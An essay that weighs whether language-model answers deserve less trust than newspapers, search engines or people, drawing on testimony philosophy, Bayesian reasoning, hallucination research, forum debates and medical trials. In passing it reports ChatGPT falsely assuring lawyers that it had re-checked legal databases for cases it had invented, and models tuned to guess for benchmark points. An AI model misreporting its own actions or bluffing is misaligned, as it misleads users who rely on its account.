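# Do language model outputs deserve less trust than other sources of information?

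## What does it mean to trust an information source?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People now ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions they used to take to an encyclopedia or a colleague. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as rivals to search engines for questions that require combining several pieces of information. Whether their answers deserve as much trust as older sources depends partly on how often the answers are right and partly on what trust is. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what trust is, mostly in discussions of testimony.

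Some terms first. A channel is any route by which a claim reaches a reader: a person, a newspaper, a search engine, a language model. Testimony is narrower. It is a statement that a speaker offers for others to believe on the speaker's word. When a student tells a teacher that she comes from Vermont, the teacher simply believes her, and the philosopher P.D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), points out that this takes two things for granted: that she knows where she is from, and that she is sincere. (Philosophers dispute whether a model, which may have no beliefs to be sincere about, can testify at all.)

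Reliability is the share of a source's claims on a given kind of question that are true. Magnus doubts that any single percentage could describe chatbots, because the figure would change with the model, the topic and the wording of the prompt. People's reliability also varies by topic, since they tend to be excellent authorities on what music they like and worse ones on politics. But a model can change faster than a person, because a developer can alter it between one conversation and the next, so a record of its past answers becomes outdated sooner than a friend's would.

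Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A source can become more reliable and still be poorly calibrated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, but that testers found a surprising number of cases in which it stated an answer confidently while unsure.

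### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance because misplaced trust can lead to betrayal, while misplaced reliance leads only to disappointment. Magnus gives an example of reliance in which a shop's website lists a product as out of stock. He believes the listing and plans accordingly, but he would not be shocked to find it wrong and would have no cause to feel betrayed. Similarly, an article in The Conversation notes that you may fairly feel betrayed if a friend carelessly lets your prize tulips die while you are away, but not if a sprinkler fails to come on.

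The same article applies this to speech. According to the assurance theory, a person who tells you that it is raining offers a kind of guarantee. If she was guessing and happened to be right, you still have a complaint, because she had no basis for the guarantee. You would have no such complaint against a thermometer stuck at 21 degrees on a day that happened to be 21 degrees.

Not everyone distinguishes trust from reliance so sharply. On what the encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. Critics reply that this leaves out what makes betrayal possible. A reader looking at a sentence on a screen can leave this dispute for later, because they first need to know whether to accept the sentence without confirming it elsewhere, which is a question about reliance. Guarantees and betrayal matter more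 once something has gone wrong and somebody has to answer for it.

A chatbot doesn't fit either example well. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues class beliefs taken from chatbots with beliefs taken from instruments, but they distinguish chatbots from other instruments because a user can ask a chatbot follow-up questions and challenge a mistaken premise. Unlike a thermometer, which measures one thing, a chatbot produces fluent sentences on nearly any subject, often using the word "I", and so invites the habits people have developed for dealing with each other.

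### Hume and Reid on other people's word

Hardly anyone could do without those habits. You know your date of birth because somebody told you, and the same is true of most of the history and nearly all of the medicine you know. Marchal and colleagues, following the philosopher John Hardwig, attribute this to limits of time and ability, because no one can master every subject. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports wide agreement among philosophers that relying on other people's word may be the only way to get anything like the breadth of knowledge we think we have. They disagree about what entitles us to that knowledge.

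The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we are entitled to believe witnesses only because we have found that their reports usually fit the facts. In Hume's view, our confidence should therefore depend on that record. It should drop when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully. It should also drop when the claim is unusual. Hume's example is an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze and refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, since a claim so far from his experience needed very strong testimony.

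Hume also argued that we believe people because they remember things well, are usually inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. He argued that we know from experience that people have these qualities, and that without that experience we would have no confidence in what they say. He saw no reason to exempt human testimony from the rule that we learn from observation which things go together.

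Thomas Reid took the opposite view in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), which *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints. He thought people had two matching natural dispositions, to speak the truth and to believe what they hear. Even great liars, he wrote, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. His best argument is that if belief in testimony came from reasoning about track records, small children would believe nobody, and trust would grow with experience. Instead, children believe everything until someone deceives them, and experience teaches them when to doubt.

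Modern philosophers call Hume's side reductionism, because it reduces the right to believe testimony to perception, memory and inference, and Reid's side non-reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes problems with both. If you need evidence that people in general speak the truth, you might check Alice by asking Bill, and Bill by asking Carly, but either you come back to Alice or the chain never ends. Local reductionists require only evidence about this speaker on this occasion. But a three-year-old has no such evidence about her parents, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel has very little, yet both seem entitled to believe what they hear. Non-reductionism seems to license gullibility. If people may believe whatever they have no reason to doubt, a reader may believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website,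 which most people think would be foolish. Hybrid views try to combine the strengths of both sides, for instance by requiring positive reasons from adults but not from young children.

Reid's view is harder to apply to language models than Hume's. Reid trusts speakers by default because he thinks humans naturally incline to truth, which nobody can assume of a program. Training might produce a similar tendency, but this would have to be tested, which is Hume's method. Hume's rule applies to models unchanged, but his reasons for confidence in people do not. A model may have the equivalent of a good memory, but an equivalent of shame at being caught in a falsehood is harder to find. Readers therefore have to gather new evidence about models' reliability, and it helps to know where a model's answers come from.

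### How a language model produces an answer

Developers begin by pretraining a model on an enormous body of text. OpenAI puts the amount for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its documentation for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, lists public internet text, material from partner organisations, and material from users and human trainers. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict better. After a vast number of repetitions, it holds a great deal of information about the world. This information is stored as tendencies to continue a text one way rather than another, and there is no table of facts that someone could open and correct.

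A model can learn false statements from false text in its training data. Tanise Pagnan Ceron, a research fellow at Bocconi University, notes that most of the web pages used in training are blog posts and forum threads that nobody checked for accuracy. Developers do filter their data. Anthropic (2026) describes removing duplicates and sorting documents by type, but it also trains on text that other models generated, which may contain those models' mistakes. Training data also goes out of date. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with training data that ended in May, so at release it already lacked anything that had changed in between.

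Clean data would not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training sentence were true. They turn writing into a yes-or-no test. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible falsehoods, and count the model as voting "valid" whenever it gives a statement more than a certain probability. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the share that it sorts wrongly, and let $\text{err}$ be the share of falsehoods in what the model writes. Then

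$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ the number of plausible false ones. The term $\delta$ measures poor calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid with their actual share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining. When the last two terms are small, a model that cannot tell true from false on a subject must often write falsehoods about it.

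Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and no pattern in the data lets a model work out a date it has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will invent at least 20% of birthdays right after pretraining. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such output is usually called a hallucination, which is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

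The theorem does not show that a finished product must hallucinate, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Whether a product hallucinates depends largely on the next stage.

That stage is post-training, which turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. Some of the feedback comes from people. Anthropic, for example, hires workers to choose between alternative answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Other feedback is automatic and comes from tests with known answers or from a second model that grades the output. Post-training removes many errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but it can also introduce errors. A worker who does not know the facts may prefer a wrong answer because it reads better. Similarly, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that automatic graders favour longer answers and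 often mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

The way tests are scored also affects whether a model guesses or admits that it doesn't know. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess. If the test also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the prominent benchmarks use the first kind of scoring and that this is a large part of why models still hallucinate. Some tests are scored differently. Anthropic now runs a factual test covering 41 subjects that records declined answers separately and weighs right answers against wrong ones.

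When someone asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning before or alongside the answer. This often helps with hard problems, but a mistake in an early step can carry through to the end.

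Some chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the text the model works from, so that the answer can draw on a source and cite it. The page may be wrong, or the model may misreport a page that is right, which Ceron lists as a known fault. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a separate paper from Kalai's despite the similar title, offers one explanation for the misreporting. A pairing that was very common in the training text can outweigh the evidence in the text the model is given, so the model gives the familiar answer instead of the correct one.

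No one has to read a language model's answer before the user receives it. Ceron emphasizes this because someone has usually read a newspaper article or encyclopedia entry before it is published. The contrast is weaker with a forum post or a remark from a friend, which no editor checks either.

### Two arguments and three questions

People draw two different conclusions from this. Some make the equal-scrutiny argument, that we should judge a report from any source by considering how plausible the claim was to begin with and how well the source tells true from false on that subject. On this view, if a model has a better record than a newspaper on some subject, it deserves more belief there, and the fact that it is a machine is not a further reason to distrust it.

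The inspection argument is that models deserve less trust because users cannot examine their reasoning as they might examine a person's. Heersmink and colleagues argue that hidden training data and opaque algorithms make it hard for users to judge how much trust a model deserves. Magnus goes further and says that even someone who knew every detail of the algorithm could not sensibly estimate how likely its output is to be true.

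The two sides often argue about different things, because "less trust" can have several meanings. Magnus recounts a 2023 incident that helps to distinguish them. A judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the decisions existed, the reply was yes, with an assurance that it had checked again in legal databases, which the program had no way to consult.

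One question is whether models are wrong more often than the alternatives. The lawyers' case can't answer it, because a single failure can't establish an error rate. That requires measuring different sources on the same kinds of question. Another question is whether a model's errors are harder to spot. They were in this case, since the invented decisions looked real enough to end up in a court filing, and a follow-up question that might have exposed a bluffing colleague produced only more false assurance. A third question is whether anyone can be held accountable for a model's errors. In this case, the lawyers were.

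## Should every channel get the same scrutiny?

Hume's advice was to weigh how unlikely a claim is against how good the witness is. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that bears the name of the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, turns this advice into arithmetic. You start with the odds that the claim is true before anyone reports it. You then multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the source is to assert the claim if it is true than if it is false. If $C$ is the claim and $R$ is the event that the source asserts it, then

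$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} \;=\; \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The same source can justify high confidence in an ordinary claim but much less in a surprising one. Suppose a source asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9. If you thought the claim was 50% likely, the report raises its odds from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. If you thought it was only 10% likely, the same report raises its odds from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%.

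The two probabilities don't matter equally. The table shows what happens when a source improves in one respect or the other.

| Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Likelihood ratio | 50% claim becomes | 10% claim becomes | 1% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 99% | 91% | 48% |

A source is far more convincing if it rarely asserts falsehoods, especially when its claims are surprising. Never missing a truth, rather than missing a tenth of them, adds little to how convincing it is.

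The equal-scrutiny argument rests mainly on the fact that the formula doesn't mention the kind of source. If a newspaper and a language model have the same two probabilities on some kind of question, their reports should change your beliefs by the same amount. A reader who has already allowed for a model's errors, and then trusts it a bit less because it is a machine, counts those errors twice. Knowing that a machine wrote something can still be evidence, since it may tell you a good deal about the two probabilities. Nor does the argument imply that every source needs the same amount of checking. Applying the same rule to a medical textbook and an anonymous forum post leads you to check the post more.

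The likelihood ratio is also different from reliability. A forecaster in a desert who predicts a dry day every day might be right 95% of the time. But the forecast is the same whether or not rain is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change your mind. A model that scores 95% on questions whose answers most people could guess may similarly provide little evidence.

### When you don't know how good the source is

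The example assumed that you know the two probabilities. Usually you have to estimate them, and what the source says affects the estimate. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their basic model, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and not otherwise. An unreliable source asserts it with a fixed probability $a$ regardless of the truth. Say you start out thinking that the source is reliable with probability $\rho$ and that the claim is true with probability $h$. After the source asserts the claim, you should believe that

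$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{h\,(\rho + a(1-\rho))}{h\rho + a(1-\rho)}, \qquad P(\text{reliable}) = \frac{h\rho}{h\rho + a(1-\rho)}$$

When $\rho$ and $a$ are both 0.5, a report of a claim you thought 50% likely raises its probability to 75% and leaves your trust in the source unchanged. If you thought the claim 10% likely, the report raises its probability only to 25%, and the chance that the source is reliable drops from 50% to about 17%. In this model, a report raises your trust in its source only when $h$, the probability you gave the claim beforehand, is greater than $a$, the probability that an unreliable source would assert it.

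Sensible people judge a stranger's reliability by checking his claims against what they already believe, but this can mislead them. Hume's Indian prince would have taken travellers for liars because they told him about frost. Similarly, someone with mistaken beliefs about medicine will trust a model less if it corrects them and more if it repeats their mistakes.

Christoph Merdes, Momme von Sydow and Ulrike Hahn compared this model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson in *Formal models of source reliability* (2021). In Olsson's model, a source can be wrong more often than chance, in which case its assertion of a claim makes the claim less likely to be true. The two models behaved surprisingly alike in simulations, but the researchers concluded that important questions about how people ought to revise their trust remain open. Neither model has a variable for whether the source is human.

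The unreliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's model resembles some philosophers' descriptions of chatbots. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot care whether what it writes is true, so its output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to the truth. The likelihood ratio still need not be 1, because it depends only on how often the statement turns up when it is true and when it is false, not on what goes on behind it. A thermometer's readings, for example, follow the temperature even though the thermometer doesn't care about the truth.

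### A colleague who says "I don't know"

Around October 2025, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued about how much to trust language models. One commenter used models for nearly everything substantial they wrote. They thought it would be foolish not to have a model check for historical mistakes before publishing, for example, an essay on why past social movements failed. They usually did not verify what the model told them unless they expected it to hallucinate on that subject.

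Somebody objected that this only added a second system with flaws much like the writer's own. The commenter replied that evidence does not work that way. They considered a model's word somewhat less trustworthy than a colleague's, but not fundamentally different. They also doubted that the objector double-checked every conversation they had with another person.

The most useful reply came from someone who did not dispute the principle. They argued that people asked about seventeenth-century Spain or methods of crop rotation will usually say they don't know, unless they badly want to look knowledgeable, and that models admit ignorance much less often. They had tried models on reproductive biology and often got summaries that were misleading, out of date, or vague in a way that felt satisfying.

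Suppose you ask a colleague and a model the same 100 questions about Spain. The colleague answers 60 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30. The model answers all 100 and gets 70 right. The model gives you more correct answers, but any single answer from the colleague deserves more trust, because about 86% of the colleague's answers are right, compared with 70% of the model's. People who praise models for how much they know and people who complain about how often they make things up can both be describing this situation accurately.

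Other replies drew on personal experience. One person's spot checks had gone so badly that they now used models only to find things humans had written. They thought models stated falsehoods far more often than early Wikipedia or anyone they knew, and in ways that were harder to notice. Another had relied on models for a research project in February 2025, then read further without them and decided that the models had left them with a very misleading overall picture.

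The first commenter granted that models invent details but thought they rarely invent the big picture. A model might get a particular rule of bankruptcy law wrong, but it would not make up a whole account of how bankruptcy works. The commenter had just used a model to learn about data centre security and was fairly sure of understanding the rough shape of the subject, though not 99% sure that everything was right. They also thought models had improved a great deal in six months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 made things up far less than its earlier reasoning models o1 and o3.

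All of this fits Bayes' rule, with one likelihood ratio for outlines and a lower one for details. But if its owner judged it correctly, the February project is a counterexample to the claim about outlines. The two people were also probably using different models on different subjects, and no one in the thread had counted anything. The thread is good evidence of what people disagree about but weak evidence of who is right, particularly now that everyone has moved on to newer models.

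A source that deserves little trust can still be worth consulting if users can spot its errors within seconds. One person in the thread was setting up a recording studio and asked models how to change settings on cameras and software. They estimated that the models made up menus and similar details about half the time, but still found them more useful than Google because they could show the model a photo of the actual screen and try again. Readers may never notice a wrong date in an essay on social movements.

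One participant also objected to checking only the risky subjects, denying that there are any. They wrote that in every field, the questions on which a model hallucinates differ from the standard ones by a small and irregular amount, and a newcomer usually can't tell where they begin. If that is right, you can't use one likelihood ratio for history and another for law, because the ratio may drop sharply from one question to the next.

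### A post about solar storms

A dispute in 2026 concerned *Solar Storms* (2026), a long post that people could examine. In it, the LessWrong user croissanthology explains how eruptions from the sun can wreck the large transformers in electricity grids. Croissanthology, who had known almost nothing about the subject beforehand, thanks Claude Opus 4.6 at the end for a lot of the research.

Readers soon found mistakes in the post. One pointed out that it treated America's 3,000 or so utilities as the bodies that would have to act in an emergency, when eight grid operators cover most of the country. Another found that its figure of $225 billion for Chinese theft of intellectual property came from a report that did not limit the figure to China. Jeffrey Heninger, who has worked on fusion plasma physics, checked a diagram that Google's Gemini had drawn. The author first defended the diagram as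 a simplification that at least showed the electrojets (electric currents high in the atmosphere) correctly. Heninger replied that some electrojets were in the wrong place, and that a current labelled as totally reversed pointed the same way as before.

In the comments on *Solar Storms*, the essayist Gwern objected to the whole process behind the post. He argued that if amateurs had found serious misstatements in the parts that were easiest to check, he could have no confidence in the harder parts. When the author said they had since smoothed over errors, Gwern replied that fixing errors one by one missed the point, since each was evidence about the process that produced it. He called the post worthless to him except perhaps as a collection of links.

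A defender thought this went too far. The defender accepted that most of the post's facts had probably come from a model and that nobody knew how many the author had checked against primary sources. But plenty of posts take their facts from New York Times articles, and relying on a model did not seem different in kind. The defender thought models might hallucinate more but expected them to be slightly safer overall, because they less often frame facts in ways that are technically true but misleading. The post reports, for instance, that storms in 2003 ruined 12 transformers in South Africa. The defender thought reading this must have made at least some difference to whether Gwern believed it happened.

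A fourth participant explained why they trusted the newspaper more. It has standards for checking facts, it can fire a reporter who invents something, and it has a reputation to lose. Readers also know roughly how reporters work, including that they interview people and sometimes leave things out, and can correct for that, but readers know much less about what kinds of error a model will make. This participant preferred something technically true but misleading to something false that sounds right unless you already know the field. When they learned that a model had done much of the research for a post, they generally did not change their beliefs at all based on it.

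In Bayesian terms, not updating means a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The defender was right that this is hard to believe of the South African transformers, since a model searching the web is surely more likely to report them if it found a source than if it didn't. But the fourth participant's second reason still holds. They said that sorting the true parts from the false ones was usually too much work to be worth doing, and for that reason it can be sensible to stop reading something even if you believe it is mostly true.

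Gwern's inference from the errors is sound in form, and Bovens and Hartmann's model lowers a source's standing by the same step. How much the errors should lower it depends on how many claims people had checked before finding them. The author thought a handful of errors was not a bad record for so many facts. Neither side had a count of the claims checked, and readers who go looking for mistakes don't pick claims at random.

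Heninger later got better evidence than a count by sending the post to Jason Derr, who studies the plasma physics of the aurora. Heninger reported that the plasma physics was mostly wrong, in both the text and the diagram. They agreed with the post's main point, that solar activity can have major effects on the grid. The commenter of the previous autumn would have predicted a correct outline with wrong details, which is roughly what they found, except that a whole layer of the explanation was also wrong.

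The author regretted not asking experts before publishing and put a notice at the top of the post, but did not think that using Google to find sources would have led to fewer errors. They had a point. According to the author, only about five substantial reports on the subject existed and they reached different conclusions, so a search engine would have left a beginner equally confused. Comparing the same writer on the same subject with a different tool is also the right test, and fairer than comparing a beginner's post with a newspaper, but nobody ran it. The author was probably wrong about the diagram, at least. They had nearly used an animation that showed the magnetic field correctly, and an image search would have turned up drawings by people who study the aurora.

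### What happened with Wikipedia

In the 2025 thread, the commenter who relied on models said the argument reminded them of the early days of Wikipedia, when people insisted it was not a real source. Magnus draws the same parallel. He quotes a 2006 New York Times piece on whether readers could judge an article credible without knowing its author, and he notes that chatbots raise the question of whether readers can judge a claim that no author has asserted.

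Trust in Wikipedia grew partly because the encyclopedia improved, so the comparison doesn't show that the worriers were wrong then or are wrong now. In 2005 a hoaxer wrote a false biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, and it stayed up for about four months. That December the English Wikipedia stopped unregistered visitors from creating articles, and its editors later adopted stricter rules for writing about living people. Over the following years they also became much stricter about requiring sources.

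Still, some of the early suspicion was excessive. Also in December 2005, before the new rules could have had much effect, *Nature* published a comparison in which expert reviewers found about four errors in a typical Wikipedia science article and about three in its Encyclopaedia Britannica counterpart. Britannica disputed the method, but the gap was smaller than most people had expected. Trust in Wikipedia grew both because readers became less suspicious and because Wikipedia improved, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

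Many readers also learned to use a Wikipedia article as an introduction to a subject and to follow its footnotes when something matters. Under Wikipedia's guidelines, editors are still not supposed to cite one Wikipedia article as a source for another. The people who said Wikipedia was not a real source were therefore right about that use.

Trust in language models should likewise depend on their track record. Models have improved, as Wikipedia did, but by a different route. When a Wikipedia editor corrects a date, every later reader gets the correction and can see who made it, whereas correcting a chatbot usually fixes only your own conversation. Wikipedia's history gives no reason to expect models to become trustworthy on the same schedule, or to assume that they aren't already trustworthy on some subjects.

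### When the argument is in front of you

So far the source has only made assertions, but sources often give reasons too, and that changes how much the source itself should count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, illustrated this with two cases in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In the first, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and it is reasonable to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. In the second, two people make surprising claims about physics, and one gives a detailed argument with references while the other's argument takes several leaps of faith. Here it is reasonable to go by the arguments.

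Yudkowsky's explanation is that experts tend to be right because they respond to good arguments. The truth of a claim affects which arguments are available for it, and those arguments affect what experts believe. If you know exactly how good the argument $A$ is, then learning that an expert $E$ accepts it tells you nothing further:

$$P(C \mid A, E) = P(C \mid A)$$

In probability terms, the argument "screens off" the expert, meaning that once you have evaluated the argument, the expert's authority is no further evidence for its conclusion. Similarly, a cook's reputation is a fair guide to whether the soup is too salty until you taste it.

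The same reasoning applies to machines. If a computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote it. And a bad argument is still bad when it comes from an impressive model.

Few arguments are like that. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that an expert is more likely to know about opposing evidence, which you can't discover by examining only the evidence you were given. He added that judging a single step may take intuitions from decades of practice. An argument can also depend on facts that you have to take on somebody's word, such as the number of transformers in the United States in an essay on solar storms. Careful reading lets you check the essay's reasoning, but such facts remain as doubtful as their source.

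In *midtermist12's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, midtermist12 complained that readers had scrutinized a post more harshly because it sounded like AI. midtermist12 accepted that someone short of time might skip such writing, but argued that anyone who did read it should judge it on its merits, and that giving the same flaw more weight because a machine was involved was prejudice.

One reply compared two reasons for distrusting a text. An essay in Comic Sans, a typeface that serious people tend to avoid, may look unpromising, but the typeface is irrelevant once you have read the essay. With a psychology paper by someone known to have faked data, you should stay suspicious even after a careful reading, because you can't tell from the paper whether the data are real. The reply left open which case AI writing resembles, and midtermist12 conceded that the reply made a stronger point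 than they had heard before. Which case applies seems to depend on the sentence. AI authorship is like the typeface when the sentence is a step of logic you can follow, but closer to the history of fraud when it is a statistic with no source, though without any suggestion of intent.

TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a more sweeping objection, that text does not screen off thought, much as an action does not screen off the intention behind it. If two people publish identical texts after different thought processes, the difference can still matter to a reader who sees only the text. Part of the argument is that readers care mainly about the mind behind the words, and that as of 2025 models had nothing of that kind behind theirs. This is persuasive if you want to know what a friend thinks about a divorce, but matters little if you want to know the boiling point of ethanol.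 The thought behind a text also affects its strength as evidence. If one author visited the archive and the other guessed, their identical sentences deserve different degrees of belief. Bayes' rule already gives that result, because the two authors have different likelihood ratios.

### The numbers still have to come from somewhere

A reader could accept the whole equal-scrutiny argument and still distrust every chatbot, because the rule covers how to use the two probabilities but gives no reason to think they are the same for a model as for a newspaper or a colleague. Several people in these disputes accepted the rule and still rated models far lower, and only measurement can show whether they were right.

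You might also not know the numbers. You have a lifetime's practice in guessing which people are likely to know what, but even a visible improvement in a model can be hard to interpret. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious answer, it may have become better in general, or its developers may have tweaked it to avoid that one answer. Asking several models, as the LessWrong commenter sometimes did, helps less than it appears to if they make the same mistakes.

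You can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this ignorance should lower your confidence. The earlier source, which asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, takes a 50% claim to 90%. Now suppose you think you are equally likely to be dealing with that source or with a worthless one, which asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true. Averaging the two gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the same claim rises only to 70%. The source may be as good as before, but you should believe it less because you can't tell that it is, just as you should with a human stranger.

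## How often are language models wrong compared with search engines, news and people?

Researchers rarely measure both of the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule to a language model's output. They usually publish a single error rate, which is of little use alone because the search engine or newspaper a reader would otherwise use also makes errors. The most useful studies test a model and an alternative source on the same questions.

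### Chatbots and search engines

In June 2026 Russia shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, turned the lie into a test question that asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. It wrote 29 more questions from false stories that Russia, China and Iran had pushed since December 2025, and the American broadcaster NPR put all 30 to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports the results. (A language model drafted the article, and human editors revised it.)

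Every chatbot rejected the premise about the monastery. Over the whole test, the chatbots refuted the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The rest fell in between. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information, which happened 18 times out of 120, or 15%. This rule was lenient, because a page with one refutation and several links to propaganda would pass, though a reader might click on any of them.

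The summaries that search engines show above their links did worse than the links. NPR collected 62 of these summaries. Google's appeared for all but three of the questions and were mostly right, Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong, and DuckDuckGo's fell between the two. Language models write these summaries too, so the test doesn't give a single figure for how reliable language models are, and the chatbots' results don't justify relying on Bing's summaries.

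The test had only thirty questions, so a few awkward ones could shift every figure. It also covered only stories that somebody had already identified as false. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the others. Chatbots may therefore succeed partly because people have already written refutations. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers marked as failures still gave useful context. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy, was more impressed, and told NPR that if three-quarters of students got such questions right with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic", although nobody gave the questions to students.

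A chatbot can also be right in everything it writes and still leave out much of what a search would have turned up. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 systems on 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They prompted each system about each topic in 200 different ways, split the answers into separate claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If $p_i$ is the share of claims that fall in group $i$, the diversity of the whole collection is

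$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten different claims that appear equally often have a diversity of 10. If one claim makes up 91% of the total and the other nine make up 1% each, the diversity is only about 1.6, because most sampled answers would contain the same claim.

The most diverse system, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621 on this measure. The top 40 pages of a Google search averaged 3,110, about 19% more, and Wright and colleagues regard that gap as a minimum. Systems were more diverse when they used search results than when they did not, and most model families became more diverse with each release. For five of the eight countries compared, English answers on country-specific topics matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one.

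This is evidence about how much a reader might miss and has little to do with error, because a false claim raises the diversity score as much as a true one. Within a family, smaller models scored higher than larger ones, though few people would expect them to be more accurate. The comparison also assumes a diligent reader. Someone who opens only the top two links may well see a narrower range of claims than someone who reads one long chatbot answer.

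### What people get right with a model's help

Medicine has the best experiments on the difference between what a model can do and what people achieve with it. Models alone have done very well against doctors. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in 159 scenarios, and each actor consulted both a doctor and a model called AMIE by text message without knowing which was which. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than the 20 primary care doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. Doctors don't usually diagnose people over text chat, which probably hurt their performance, and actors with a script may describe their symptoms better than frightened patients do.

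When people consult a language model about a medical problem, the result depends a great deal on their own part in the conversation. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked what might be wrong and what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so at most 34.5% of the time, compared with 47% for the other participants. They were also no better than the others at deciding what to do.

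Many participants typed in only part of the scenario, so the models answered with incomplete information. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, often alongside wrong ones, but the participant left it out of their final answer. Neither problem means that the models' medical statements were mostly false. But a model can score 95% on medical cases while the people who consult it are right far less often.

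In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. But the doctors who could use it scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

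People can also rely on a model too much. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran a randomised experiment in which people compared cars using either a search engine or a search tool built on a language model. On routine questions, the model's users were faster and about as accurate. On a question the model got wrong, they did much worse than the people using the search engine, because many of them accepted its answer.

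All these trials used models from 2023 or 2024. Later models contain more knowledge, and one that prompted users for missing symptoms might close much of the gap that Bean's team found. A higher score for the model alone would not be enough to show that the gap had narrowed.

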